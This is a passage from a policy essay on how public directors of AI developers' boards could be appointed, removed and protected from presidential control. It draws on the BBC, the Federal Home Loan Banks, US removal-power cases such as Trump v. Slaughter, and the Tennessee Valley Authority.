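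Without the German court's extension to committees, three public directors could all join a safety committee of five and control it. They could also control a full board meeting if attendance were poor. Requiring seven directors to be present would prevent this, but would also let any three directors, including the public ones, block a meeting by staying away.

None of this helps if two of the other six directors secretly side with the president, because they and the three public directors would form a majority of the nine-member board. If the government also owned voting shares, it could openly help elect those two, so a cap on public directors should also count every director whose election depended on the government's votes.

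### The BBC Board

The British government appoints a little over a third of the BBC's board. Barnett (2025), in *The political meddling that led to BBC crisis*, describes a board of 14 on which ministers choose the chair and one member for each of the UK's four nations. The board chooses the other nine members, five non-executive directors and four executives. The government's appointees take part in those choices, so ministers may indirectly influence more than the five seats they fill.

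In November 2025 the BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned after a leaked memo criticised the corporation's journalism, including its editing of a speech by Donald Trump. Barnett, an academic who has long defended public broadcasting, says the board argued while the BBC neither defended itself nor admitted the mistake. He writes that the political appointees apparently led the dissent, especially Sir Robbie Gibb, who was communications director for the Conservative prime minister Theresa May. Gibb has called talk of a politically motivated coup "ridiculous", according to the news story *BBC proposes changes to board appointments after concerns over political interference*.

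The board met in private, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The BBC did make an error in editing the speech, and a conscientious director with no party ties might have pressed the matter just as hard. But if Barnett is right, five of the 14 members could help to paralyse the board even though they could not outvote the other nine. An AI developer's board might be paralysed in a similar way if it argued for weeks about whether to correct a model's answers on the president.

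Gibb's case also suggests that an appointee does not always serve the government in power. The UK government's *Sir Robbie Gibb reappointed as BBC Board Member for England* gives his second term as May 2024 to May 2028. Labour won the election two months into that term, so during the crisis he was a Conservative appointee under a Labour prime minister. His seat may have left the outgoing government with some influence, but it gave the new one none.

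Critics had already questioned the choice of Richard Sharp, a former Conservative donor who became chair in 2021 and resigned two years later over his links to Boris Johnson. Neither Sharp nor Gibb held political office when he joined the board, so the German definition of people close to the state probably would not have covered them. The German ban on the executive choosing the remaining members would have been more useful, because ministers selected both men.

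The government said in December 2025 that it would consider its role in appointments to the BBC's board. The Media Reform Coalition (2026), a campaign group, objects that the plans would let ministers keep choosing at least the chair. It cites a BBC survey in which only 43% of 872,000 respondents thought the BBC was effective at being independent of government. Most respondents presumably chose to take part, so the figure may not represent the public.

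On 1 October 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended ending political appointments to the BBC's board (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). It also wanted the BBC to consider choosing its chair independently (Cooper-Fiske, *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*). The government planned to publish its own proposals before Christmas.

### Lists and elections at the Federal Home Loan Banks

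The Federal Home Loan Banks lend money to the banks, insurers and other institutions that own them. Between 2006 and 2008, three different appointment methods applied to the seats intended for outside directors, which makes the Home Loan Banks useful for comparing those methods.

At first the regulator, then called the Federal Housing Finance Board, chose the directors at its own discretion. The president appointed four of the regulator's five members with the Senate's consent. The Bush administration gained leverage by blocking new appointments for three years while it pressed Congress to tighten supervision of housing finance. National Mortgage News' *FHLBank public interest directors extended* reports that 57 seats were empty and only 25 directors were still serving when Democrats in Congress threatened a hearing.

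In January 2007 the regulator switched to nominating lists. Under the Federal Housing Finance Board's *Federal Home Loan Bank Appointive Directors* (2007), each bank's board had to propose two qualified people for every vacancy. The regulator had to choose from that list, but could ask for more names if it did not fill every seat. National Mortgage News' *New process for FHLBank appointments* describes the purpose as avoiding political interference. But the change also meant that the banks selected the candidates who would represent the public on their own boards.

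The right to ask for more names gives a president more chances to find a director who would privately do what he wanted. Suppose one in ten qualified people would do so, and the nominating body can't tell which. A list of two then has a 19% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²). If the president can reject two lists and see a third, the chance rises to 47%, because he has seen six names. With a single list of ten, it is 65%. Short lists and a limit on rejections therefore protect a board better than a long list does. The Sanders bill also uses lists.

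Congress replaced the lists in July 2008 and gave the vote to the lenders that own each bank. FHFA's *Federal Home Loan Bank Boards of Directors* (2008) describes the new elections, in which a bank's board consults an advisory council and nominates candidates, and the regulator may comment on them before the vote. At least two of the seats must go to people with experience of representing consumers or communities. A board may nominate as few as one candidate per seat, in which case the board effectively chooses the director. The regulator allowed this because good candidates might not apply without a guaranteed seat.

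FHFA, the regulator, later asked in its *FHLBank 3.13.23 Roundtable Discussion Questions* (2023) whether the owners had "too much control over the selection of independent directors". It proposed new rules for the boards, then withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Elections did not remove the executive's influence either, because the head of the regulator still decides how many seats each board has. In 2025 Pulte cut the boards of nine of the eleven banks. National Mortgage News' *Pulte slashes Federal Home Loan Bank board seats* notes that New York, Chicago and San Francisco, all Democratic cities, lost the most, with four seats each. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution said that, on a charitable reading, the boards had become "big and bloated", but he questioned whether Pulte still deserved the benefit of the doubt. The evidence of partisanship is mixed. The Topeka bank lost the seats of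 a law professor who writes about the January 6 attack on the Capitol and a Republican state legislator. A law on public directors could avoid the question of partisan motive by fixing the size of the board.

If an AI developer's shareholders elected its public directors, the people who already control the company, such as Anthropic's founders, would decide who filled the public seats. A national election would give the directors a mandate from the public, but few voters would know the candidates, and parties, wealthy donors or the developers could pay for the campaigns.

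### Approved directors at defence contractors

The Defense Department lets some foreign-owned companies do classified work only if their boards include outside directors. These directors must be American citizens who can get a security clearance and have no earlier ties to the company or its owner. Under a common arrangement called a special security agreement, the foreign parent keeps its own representatives on the board, but the outside directors must outnumber them. The company finds the candidates, and a Defense Department agency approves or rejects them.

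BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, runs its American subsidiary this way. Michael Chertoff, who was secretary of homeland security under President George W. Bush, became chairman of the subsidiary's board in 2012. He is a typical choice, since retired generals and former security officials know the work and already have the government's trust. The department's approval may do little to check how directors perform later. The Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that the department could not ensure that its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient.

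The arrangement is meant to protect secrets from a foreign owner, not to protect a company from the president. Directors who share the Pentagon's outlook are an advantage at an arms manufacturer, but at an AI developer in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance, that outlook could decide the result. Approval would be safer if officials could refuse a candidate only on grounds listed in law, such as a failed security check or a financial conflict, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

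### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, trustees can already choose most of the directors. When the company introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it planned to have five trustees. Anthropic chose the first ones, who would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust's choices for the board have included Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both are experienced technology executives whom ordinary investors might also have picked, but that is little evidence of how they would vote in a dispute over safety.

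The trust's main advantage over the other methods is that a president has no formal role in it. He could still pressure trustees who have other jobs, especially at organisations that need government money. Influence from the company is the more obvious problem. The founders chose the first trustees, and trustees who pick their own successors may keep picking people like themselves. The 2023 design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement.

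Directors chosen by a private trust are not public directors, because no public authority chooses them. Congress could create a similar trust by law and authorise it to choose directors. Universities, professional societies and consumer groups could each name a trustee. A limit on how long any organisation kept its seat would prevent the largest ones from holding theirs permanently. Neither the president nor the founders would choose directors directly, but both would have good reason to court the organisations that named the trustees.

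### Qualifications, conflicts and serving officials

Minimum qualifications stop a president from appointing friends who know nothing about the work. At the Federal Home Loan Banks, an ordinary independent director must know about a subject such as auditing or risk management. *12 USC 1427* requires a public-interest director to have more than four years' experience representing consumers or communities. Before 2008, the director needed only to come from an organisation that had done such work for more than two years. For an AI developer, the law could require each public director to have experience in machine learning, computer security, safety testing or civil liberties, and the public directors as a group to cover several of these fields.

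The home-loan rules also bar independent directors from working for any of the banks' members or borrowers. A similar rule for AI would exclude employees and shareholders of developers, chip manufacturers and large cloud companies. If it also excluded everyone who had ever worked for one, few candidates would understand how training works. It would be more practical to require candidates to sell their shares and wait a year or two after leaving such a company.

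Serving officials are the simplest group to exclude. Pulte's general counsel answers to Pulte in his main job, so nobody could expect him to oppose Pulte in the boardroom. A ban could also cover campaign staff, party officers and large political donors. Former officials are harder to exclude. Gibb left Downing Street in July 2019 and joined the BBC board 22 months later, so a two-year ban would have delayed him by only two months. A four-year ban, the length of a presidential term, would exclude most people who had recently worked for the incumbent, but not a friend who had never held a post. Public hearings and a published list of past employers, clients and donations would help legislators and journalists look for such ties.

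### Democratic accountability

If trustees or professional bodies choose public directors, voters can't remove the people responsible for a bad choice. Trustees who elect one another would have no better mandate from voters than the companies' founders have. This objection is especially hard for supporters of public directors to dismiss, because they make the same complaint about the companies' executives.

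In *Kontrolle funktioniert nicht* (Grimm and Maier 2014), Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German constitutional court, defends a limited role for elected politicians in supervising public broadcasters. He argues that the state may have some part in supervising these broadcasters because it sets them up, defines their task and funds them. His argument carries over only partly to AI developers, which private investors created. But a legislature that established public directors would decide their purpose, their powers and who could choose them, and voters could hold it responsible for those rules. Judges and central bankers work on similar terms in many democracies.

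A president can also claim a broader mandate than voters gave him. Voters elect a president to govern through public acts that courts and legislatures can examine. Few voters will know what a director said at a confidential meeting, and fewer still will change their vote because of it, so letting the president alone choose directors gives voters less control than it appears to. It does make one person clearly responsible, which a complicated system of lists and trustees may not.

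Elected politicians could fill some of the public seats without any one politician filling all of them. On a board of nine, the president might choose one public director with the Senate's consent, the opposition might choose another, and an independent body might supply a list of candidates for the third. A president who captured his own appointee would then have one vote in nine. But the three public directors would also agree less often, and splitting their votes would make them much weaker, including against a founder who wants to release a dangerous model.

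## Who may remove public directors, and on what grounds

Letting the president, the opposition and an independent body each choose a public director protects a board only if the president can't dismiss the other two directors. The power to remove directors may matter even more than the power to appoint them, because a president has to guess how an appointee will behave for several years, and removal lets the president correct a bad guess.

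Suppose again that one qualified person in ten would privately do what the president wanted, and that he can't tell which. If he appoints one director and can't remove that person, he has a 10% chance of getting a compliant one. If he can dismiss and replace the director up to four times, he can try five people, and the chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The real figure would be higher, because some people who would otherwise have resisted will comply to keep the seat, so the president may never need to dismiss anyone.

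A president can control a director he can dismiss at will. If no elected official can remove a director, the director can resist the president, but can also neglect the work, go easy on the company in the hope of a job there, or impose personal views about AI on everyone who uses its models. Legislators can look for a compromise in the grounds for dismissal, the procedure, and the choice of who decides, though in the United States the Supreme Court ruled out some of the usual compromises in June 2026.

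### Humphrey's Executor and Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years Congress could protect some of a president's appointees from dismissal without cause. The leading case began in 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his New Deal. The FTC polices unfair business practices, and the law let a president remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Humphrey, who had since died. It reasoned that the FTC's work was closer to a legislature's or a court's than to the executive's, and that people whom a president can dismiss at will are unlikely to stay independent of him. Congress later gave members of dozens of other agencies similar protection.

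In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He cited none of the statutory grounds for removal. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court sided with him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution's grant of executive power to one president. Roberts reasoned that the president can't enforce every law himself, so officers do it for him, and he can answer to voters for what they do only if he can dismiss them. The majority found support in the debates of 1789, when the First Congress accepted that a president could remove department heads without the Senate's agreement. The FTC writes binding rules, judges alleged violations itself, and sues companies for penalties that have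 reached billions of dollars. The majority considered all of this executive work and concluded that the president had to be able to remove the people who did it.

Roberts also made a democratic argument that supporters of protecting public directors from removal need to answer. He wrote that when officials under a president use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". In his view, agencies that escape the president's control often become more obedient to Congress rather than more neutral. A protected public director might pay close attention to a senator who could call a hearing.

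Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, replied that Congress had long been free to weigh accountability to the president against expertise and impartiality. Most usefully for board design, she argued that other safeguards depend on protection from removal. A law can reserve seats for both parties, but without that protection a president can dismiss everyone from the other party. He can also cut short a long term, or shrink a commission by firing members and leaving their seats empty. The FTC had only two of its five members left when the Court ruled. Party balance among public directors could disappear just as quickly.

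Sotomayor also pointed out that presidents had always influenced protected agencies by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets. That weakens the majority's portrayal of officials as beyond anyone's control, but it also means that a president would still have ways to influence a public director who was protected from removal.

The majority declined to define executive power completely, but accepted that a body with none of it can remain independent. It noted that Congress has chartered many organisations that are clearly not part of the executive, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points to the opinion's closest thing to a definition, that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties".

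### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over Bill Pulte's mortgage-fraud allegations. Federal Reserve governors serve fourteen-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause". The Court ruled for Cook because Trump had not given her a fair chance to respond.

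The government hadn't challenged the Federal Reserve's protection as unconstitutional, but the majority upheld it in reply to a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas. Its main reason was that the First and Second Banks of the United States, which it saw as the Federal Reserve's predecessors, had managed the currency without full presidential control. A year earlier, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court had called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, however, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings of 29 June, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

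The history of the Second Bank mostly weighs against removal protection for public directors of AI developers, although these companies are even more private than the Federal Reserve. Roberts noted in *Cook* that the president could both appoint and remove the bank's five government directors, while the other twenty answered only to private shareholders. President Jackson could therefore have dismissed Henry Gilpin and his colleagues while he was asking them for reports on the bank. The bank's independence came from its private majority, not from any protection for the government's directors.

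Congress probably couldn't solve the problem by having the Federal Reserve choose AI developers' public directors either. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers far removed from monetary policy.

*Cook* is more helpful on what "for cause" protection means in practice. The Court rejected the government's argument that only the president could judge whether he had cause. It said judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct was, whether it had any connection to the official's duties, and whether it showed unfitness for the job or the president simply wanted a "more congenial" replacement. The official must also receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A written exchange can be enough, but Trump's social media post, "Cook must resign, now!!!", was not.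 A judge can order that the official remain in office while the case continues.

These rules depend on how Congress words the law. A fixed term alone doesn't protect an official from removal, because the Court treats the term as a maximum. Courts have assumed since the nineteenth century that whoever appoints an official can remove them, unless the law provides otherwise. A statute that gave public directors six-year terms but had no removal provision would therefore let the president dismiss them at will.

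Even a well-worded clause leaves a president room to search for a pretext. The allegations against Cook concerned mortgages she took out before she joined the Federal Reserve. A president could similarly search a public director's tax returns or an old security-clearance form. The district court ruled that conduct before an appointment could not count as cause under the Federal Reserve Act, but the Supreme Court left the question open. Congress could settle it for public directors by excluding earlier conduct unless the director had hidden it from the people making the appointment.

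The ruling also did not guarantee that Cook would keep her job, because the Court left Trump free to try again to remove her after giving her a proper hearing. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes him as saying that his administration would "take appropriate action immediately".

### Officials who vote the government's shares

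If the government owns shares in an AI developer, someone has to vote them. The Commerce Department votes the government's Intel shares, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, so *Slaughter* changes nothing there. The case would be harder if Congress gave the shares to an independent body whose members were protected from removal, so that the president could not choose a company's directors through them.

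*Springer v. Government of the Philippine Islands* (1928) is a precedent against such a body. The Philippine government, then under American rule, owned almost all the shares in the National Coal Company. The legislature had given the power to vote them to a committee made up of the American governor-general and the heads of the two legislative chambers, who could outvote him. The U.S. Supreme Court struck this down, holding that choosing the managers of a business in which the government has an interest is executive work, which legislators may not do.

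Defenders of an independent body could reply that *Springer* was about legislators taking the power for themselves, and that the committee in that case had no protection from removal for the Court to consider. They could add that any investor votes shares. Unlike the FTC, a shareholder can't fine anyone or write rules with the force of law. But shareholders with enough votes can replace the people who run a company, and a body doing that with public property under a federal law looks much more like part of the executive than the Boy Scouts do. Its protection from removal would probably be at serious risk, which is a problem for the removal clause of the Sanders bill.

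The Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement fund for federal employees, invests heavily in American companies. Congress avoided the question of who may remove public directors by forbidding the government to vote the plan's shares. A fund under the same rule could still share AI companies' profits with the public, but it would have no say in who sits on their boards.

### Whether a public director is a federal officer

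*Slaughter* applies to officers who exercise executive power. An "officer of the United States" holds a continuing position established by law and has significant authority under federal law, as the Supreme Court put it in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). A director whom the president appoints to a private company's board is an intermediate case between a cabinet secretary, who is an officer, and a director elected by private shareholders, who is not.

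There are good reasons to think such a director is not an officer. The power to vote on a budget or dismiss a chief executive comes from Delaware corporate law, and every other director has it too. One public director among nine can't order the company to do anything. If the job also includes sending reports to Congress, that resembles investigating and informing, which the Court distinguished in *Buckley*, and again in *Slaughter*, from enforcing the law.

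On the other side, a federal law would create the seat, the president would fill it, and the director would serve a public purpose. Congress can't avoid the question by calling the job private. When it set up a board to regulate accounting firms in 2002, it classified the board as a private nonprofit corporation whose members were not government officers. But in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), both sides agreed that for constitutional purposes the board was part of the government and its members were officers. Unlike a company director, however, the accounting board could punish firms.

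Whether Congress can protect public directors from removal by the president probably depends on their powers. It could probably protect a director who had only a single vote and a duty to report, because using those powers would be hard to describe as carrying out a mandate against private parties. If the law let public directors block the release of a dangerous model against the company's wishes, they would be enforcing federal policy on a private business, and under *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss them. Congress may therefore have to choose between public directors with modest powers whom it can protect and powerful ones whom the president can dismiss. This is a problem for supporters who want public directors to be able to stop a reckless founder.

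Misjudging whether Congress may protect a director from removal could have serious consequences. When the Supreme Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out the protection and leaves the rest of the law in force. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether to do this for the FTC. If courts did this to a law on public directors, the directors would keep their seats and powers but the president could dismiss them, which is what Congress had tried to prevent. To avoid this, the law could provide that public directors lose their votes or their seats if courts strike down the protection.

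Another safeguard would make dismissal less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members or a supermajority before an agency acts. Suppose a law let the public directors demand a sixty-day delay only when all three seats were full, and required Senate consent for replacements. A president who dismissed an independent-minded director could not use the power until the Senate approved a successor. But the vacancy would also suspend the power, which a president friendly to the company might want.

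Letting a court or a department head appoint the directors might also help protect them, because *Slaughter* did not explicitly address lower-ranking officers whom the president doesn't appoint. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court approved protection from removal for an independent counsel, a prosecutor chosen by judges to investigate senior officials. But *A President Unbound*, published by the California Law Review, argues that *Slaughter* effectively overruled other cases along with *Humphrey's Executor*. Relying on *Morrison* to protect a new kind of director would therefore be risky.

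### The dispute over the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

Some of these questions came up in 2025 at the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. The president appoints all its directors with the Senate's consent, but under the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 the corporation is not a government agency and its directors are not federal officers. The act also forbids federal officials to control the corporation, and it gives directors six-year terms but sets no rules for removing them.

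On 28 April 2025 the White House emailed three of the corporation's five directors to say that Trump had dismissed them. They sued the next day. The government relied on the old rule that whoever appoints an official can also remove them. The directors answered that a president who could dismiss them at will could control the corporation, which the act forbids. The board also changed its bylaws so that nobody, including the president, could remove a director unless two thirds of the others agreed.

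In June a federal judge declined to issue a preliminary injunction for the directors. They stayed anyway, and in July the Justice Department sued to remove them. Congress withdrew the corporation's funding the same month, before the courts had settled the constitutional question. The directors had kept their seats for months but had little power without the funding, and in January 2026 the board voted to dissolve the corporation.

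A similar case depended on whether an organisation's work involved executive power. Congress had created the US Institute of Peace as an independent nonprofit corporation and limited the president's power to remove its directors. Trump dismissed most of them in 2025. A district judge ruled that the institute did not exercise executive power and that the dismissals were unlawful. An appeals court suspended her ruling a few weeks later because it thought the institute's work abroad probably did involve executive power. If peace-building can count as executive power, a president might argue that supplying the military does too, although an AI developer would do that work as a contractor and not on Congress's instructions.

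The president's case would be weaker at an AI developer for other reasons. Congress created neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, private investors own most of their shares, and public directors would be a minority on a board whose other members the president had not chosen.

### When a company becomes part of the state

A majority of public directors could change the legal status of the whole company. In *Lebron*, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak, which had refused to display an artist's political billboard at New York's Penn Station. Amtrak argued that it was a private company because the law that created it said so. The Court accepted that Congress could decide whether laws on government agencies applied to Amtrak, but held that Congress could not exempt Amtrak from the Constitution.

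The ruling depended partly on the government's permanent authority to appoint most of Amtrak's directors. The government could also appoint most of the directors of Conrail, a freight railway set up in the 1970s, but Conrail had been treated differently because that control was temporary and served to protect federal loans.

If the government gained a majority on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic, a court might still consider the company private because Congress had not created it. If Congress rebuilt the company under a new federal charter and reserved most board seats for government appointees indefinitely, the company would look much more like Amtrak. An emergency takeover might be worst for users, because the executive could run an AI developer for years without its users gaining any constitutional rights against it. A federal appeals court decided in 2017 that Fannie Mae was not a government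 body, even though its regulator had complete control of it, because that control was not permanent.

A developer that became part of the state could be sued under the First Amendment if it cut off a supplier to the opposition party shortly before an election because of the supplier's political views. It might also need a warrant, or a legal exception to the warrant requirement, to search users' conversations for signs of misuse, which private developers do routinely. Its employees would gain some of the limited protection that public workers have when they speak about matters of public concern.

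People would find it harder to challenge how the model discusses the president, because governments may express their own opinions and the executive could claim that the model's answers were government speech. A court might reject that claim if users took the answers for neutral information, but challengers could not count on it. The company would also lose most of its ability to use the Constitution against the government. Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon punished it for its views would make little sense if Anthropic belonged to the same government.

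State status would give users rights against the company, but it could also make the directors easier to remove. In 2015 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government when deciding how much regulatory power Congress could give it. The directors who controlled an AI developer treated the same way might count as federal officers. If their work was executive, *Slaughter* would let the president dismiss them and so gain control of the people running the company.

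### Protection in the company's charter

*Slaughter* limits what Congress can do, so a company might put protection against removal in its own charter instead. Delaware's default rules would not provide it, because shareholders there can normally remove a director with or without cause. If the charter lets the holder of a special share elect a director, only that holder can remove the director without cause. A golden share held by the executive would therefore usually let the president dismiss the director at will.

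A Delaware company's charter can bar shareholders from removing directors without cause only if the company has a staggered board, on which directors' terms end in different years, or uses cumulative voting. Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down such a bar in a 2015 case about the oil company VAALCO, which had neither. A developer that wanted to protect its public directors in this way would have to adopt one of those arrangements.

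Delaware law makes it fairly hard to remove a director for cause. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the court held that directors facing such removal must receive specific charges and a chance to answer them. It also held that a director's desire to take over the company's management was not cause, but that a deliberate campaign of harassment could be. Under this standard, a public director who merely kept voting against the president's wishes should be safe from removal for cause.

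The White House might object that a president can't sign away his authority over a federal officer, even in a private contract. Its argument would be weaker if the director had only the ordinary powers that Delaware gives every board member. A more practical danger is that the board, a majority of shareholders and the holder of the golden share could together amend the charter to remove the protection. A president and a company's founders might well agree to do so if they both wanted to be rid of an awkward director. Requiring the consent of a body that neither controls would make the protection harder to remove.

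Accountability would suffer, because voters do not help write a company's charter and few will read it. Elected officials would choose the director but could do little about one who performed badly without committing misconduct.

### Removal by a court or by fellow directors

A law could give judges, instead of the president, the power to dismiss public directors. Delaware's Court of Chancery already has a narrow version of this power. It can remove a director who has already been convicted of a felony connected with the job, or found by a court to have breached the duty of loyalty, if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. A federal law could add grounds such as passing board papers to a political campaign or persistently failing to attend meetings.

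If the Justice Department alone could bring a case to remove a director, the president would decide which directors had to defend themselves, and could leave loyal ones alone. Congress could also let other directors, shareholders or an independent inspector bring cases. Removal by a court is realistic only for directors who are not executive officers, since the president would have a right to dismiss executive officers himself.

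Courts decide removal cases slowly. Ten months passed between Trump's letter dismissing Cook and the Supreme Court's ruling, which decided only whether she could stay in office for the time being. A public director who was leaking security flaws to a friend in the White House could do a lot of damage in that time. A judge could suspend the director's access to sensitive papers while the case continued, without deciding whether the director should lose the seat. But even a fast court can judge only misconduct, so if a director attends every meeting and breaks no rule but approves every risky release, the public has no remedy until the term ends.

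Fellow directors would know much sooner whether someone was doing the job properly. Delaware law doesn't let a board remove its own members, so Congress would have to authorise it. As a compromise, the law on the US Institute of Peace let the president remove a director if eight members of the board recommended it.

On a board of nine with three public directors, removing one of the three by a two-thirds vote of the other eight would take six votes. The six directors who are not public could do this on their own, so a founder with allies on the board could get rid of a public director who repeatedly raised safety concerns. A threshold of seven would require support from at least one other public director, but it would also let two public directors loyal to the president protect a third. In either case, voters would have little influence over the decision, and the company would gain some power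 over the person meant to oversee it.

### Published reasons and the European Media Freedom Act

Congress could leave the president free to dismiss public directors but require him to give reasons. This would reduce accountability very little, since an elected person would still decide and voters would learn why, but it would protect directors less than any other option. American law requires a president to give Congress thirty days' notice and detailed reasons before he removes an inspector general, an internal watchdog at a federal agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without doing so. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

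Requiring a government to give reasons for dismissing a director has more effect if someone can test those reasons. The European Media Freedom Act, a European Union law whose rules on public broadcasters have applied since August 2025, requires that the heads and management boards of these broadcasters have terms long enough to let them work independently. A government may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, when they no longer meet conditions that national law has set in advance. It must give them notice and a justification, and they must be able to challenge the decision in court.

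These rules resemble what the Supreme Court required for Lisa Cook, and they would suit public directors who are not executive officers. Their main weakness is that each country writes its own conditions for dismissal, so a government could choose a vague one, such as loss of public trust, and then help to cause that loss. Judges would also have to decide whether an editor or director was still fit for the work, and voters can't hold judges responsible for that decision.

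Governments can sometimes remove officials without dismissing them, by abolishing their posts or the institution they run. In July 2024, before the European rules applied, Slovakia's parliament replaced the national public broadcaster with a new one, which ended the director general's term early. Congress could likewise abolish the public seats at AI developers, however well the law protected the people in them. But it would have to pass another law, with a public debate and recorded votes. Elected politicians could therefore act against failing public directors without letting a president threaten one of them in private.

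## Terms of office, staggering and vacancies

A president who can't dismiss public directors has to wait for their terms to end or for them to leave. How long that takes depends on the length of the terms, whether they end in different years, and who fills vacancies.

### How quickly a president can fill a board

If a board has *n* seats and its directors serve *T*-year terms that end at even intervals, the official who appoints them fills *n*/*T* seats a year. That official will have filled half the seats after *T*/2 years, regardless of the board's size. The table applies this to a seven-seat board, where four seats are a majority.

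| Terms for seven seats | Seats filled a year | Seats filled in four years | Time to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, staggered | 1.4 | 5 or 6 | About 2.9 years |
| Five years, all ending together | None, then all 7 | 0 or 7 | Whenever the terms end |
| Fourteen years, staggered | 0.5 | 2 | 8 years |
| Fourteen years, staggered, with 10% leaving early each year | Up to 1.2 | Up to 4.8 | About 3.3 years at that rate |
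| Any length, with at-will removal | No limit | Up to 7 | As long as it takes to replace people |

If directors serve staggered five-year terms, a president gains a majority of the board with more than a year of a four-year presidency left. If all the terms end on the same day, he fills no seats until that day and then fills all of them. That day would fall within four out of five presidencies.

The Federal Reserve has seven governors who serve fourteen-year terms, with one term ending every two years. On this schedule, a president can fill two seats in four years and a majority only after eight.

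Governors often leave early, though. If each of the seven has a 10% chance of leaving early in any year, an average of 0.7 seats a year would open early, in addition to the 0.5 that open on schedule. Some of the people who leave would be the president's own appointees. Counting only seats held by his predecessors' appointees, he would fill an average of 3.7 in four years and have a 56% chance of filling at least four, a majority.

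In his first term, President Trump appointed four new Federal Reserve governors, twice as many as the schedule of staggered terms provided. But the three who had joined by December 2018 voted with their colleagues to raise interest rates that month, despite his public objections.

If directors serve staggered terms of *T* years, a president fills 4/*T* of the seats in four years. To deny a one-term president a majority, a law needs terms of at least eight years, or sixteen if the president might serve twice. If an AI developer had three public directors with staggered five-year terms, as in the Sanders bill, a president would fill two or three of the seats in four years. With twelve-year terms, the president would fill one.

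At-will removal cancels all of this. Only the search for replacements, and the Senate if it must consent, can then slow a president down.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority since 2025

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, supplies about 10 million people in seven states. Under the TVA Act (govinfo), the president appoints its nine directors to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and five directors make a quorum, the minimum for a valid meeting. TVA had three directors until Congress changed the rules in 2004. Justia's *2003 US Code* (2003) lists nine-year terms and a quorum of two. The change cut the time a president needs to appoint a majority from six years to about 2.8.

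At the start of 2025 the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had six directors and three empty seats, according to the Sierra Club, a campaign group, in *Trump's Intervention Leaves TVA Paralyzed Without Board Members* (2025). Trump dismissed Michelle Moore on 27 March. The other five directors then promoted TVA's chief operating officer, Don Moul, to chief executive, although Tennessee's Republican senators wanted an outsider. A day later Trump dismissed the chair, Joe Ritch, which left the board one short of a quorum (Camacho, *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum*, 2025). In June he dismissed Beth Geer. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reports that he gave no reason. It also reports that he dismissed two directors in his first term after TVA decided to outsource work overseas, and that TVA reversed the decision.

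The remaining directors could keep the company running but not start programmes or change its direction. Management began to adjust anyway. The Independent's *US's largest public utility says it now doesn't want to close two* reports that in May 2025 Moul told investors TVA would reconsider how long to run its coal plants, and that officials were studying Trump's executive orders on coal.

Trump nominated four directors to the TVA board in July 2025, and the Senate confirmed them on 18 December, according to T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors*. On 11 February 2026 the board met with a quorum for the first time in nearly a year. Mother Jones' *How Trump appointees derailed a clean energy future* (2026) reports that all seven directors voted to drop renewable energy as a priority, end diversity programmes and keep two coal plants open past their planned closing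 dates. The board also let Elon Musk's xAI double the power it draws. TVA (2026) described the coal decision as "aligning with the Administration's energy dominance strategy".

It is unclear whether the new policy depended on the dismissals, although they look like its cause. With three seats already empty and Ritch's term due to end in May 2025, Trump could have filled four seats that year without dismissing anyone. His appointees would then have been four of nine directors, whereas the dismissals gave them a majority of four of seven. But the other three directors, whom WPKY's *Despite Growth TVA Facing Board Upheaval* identifies as President Biden's nominees, also voted for the changes. If Moore and Geer had stayed and voted against them, the changes would still have passed seven to two.

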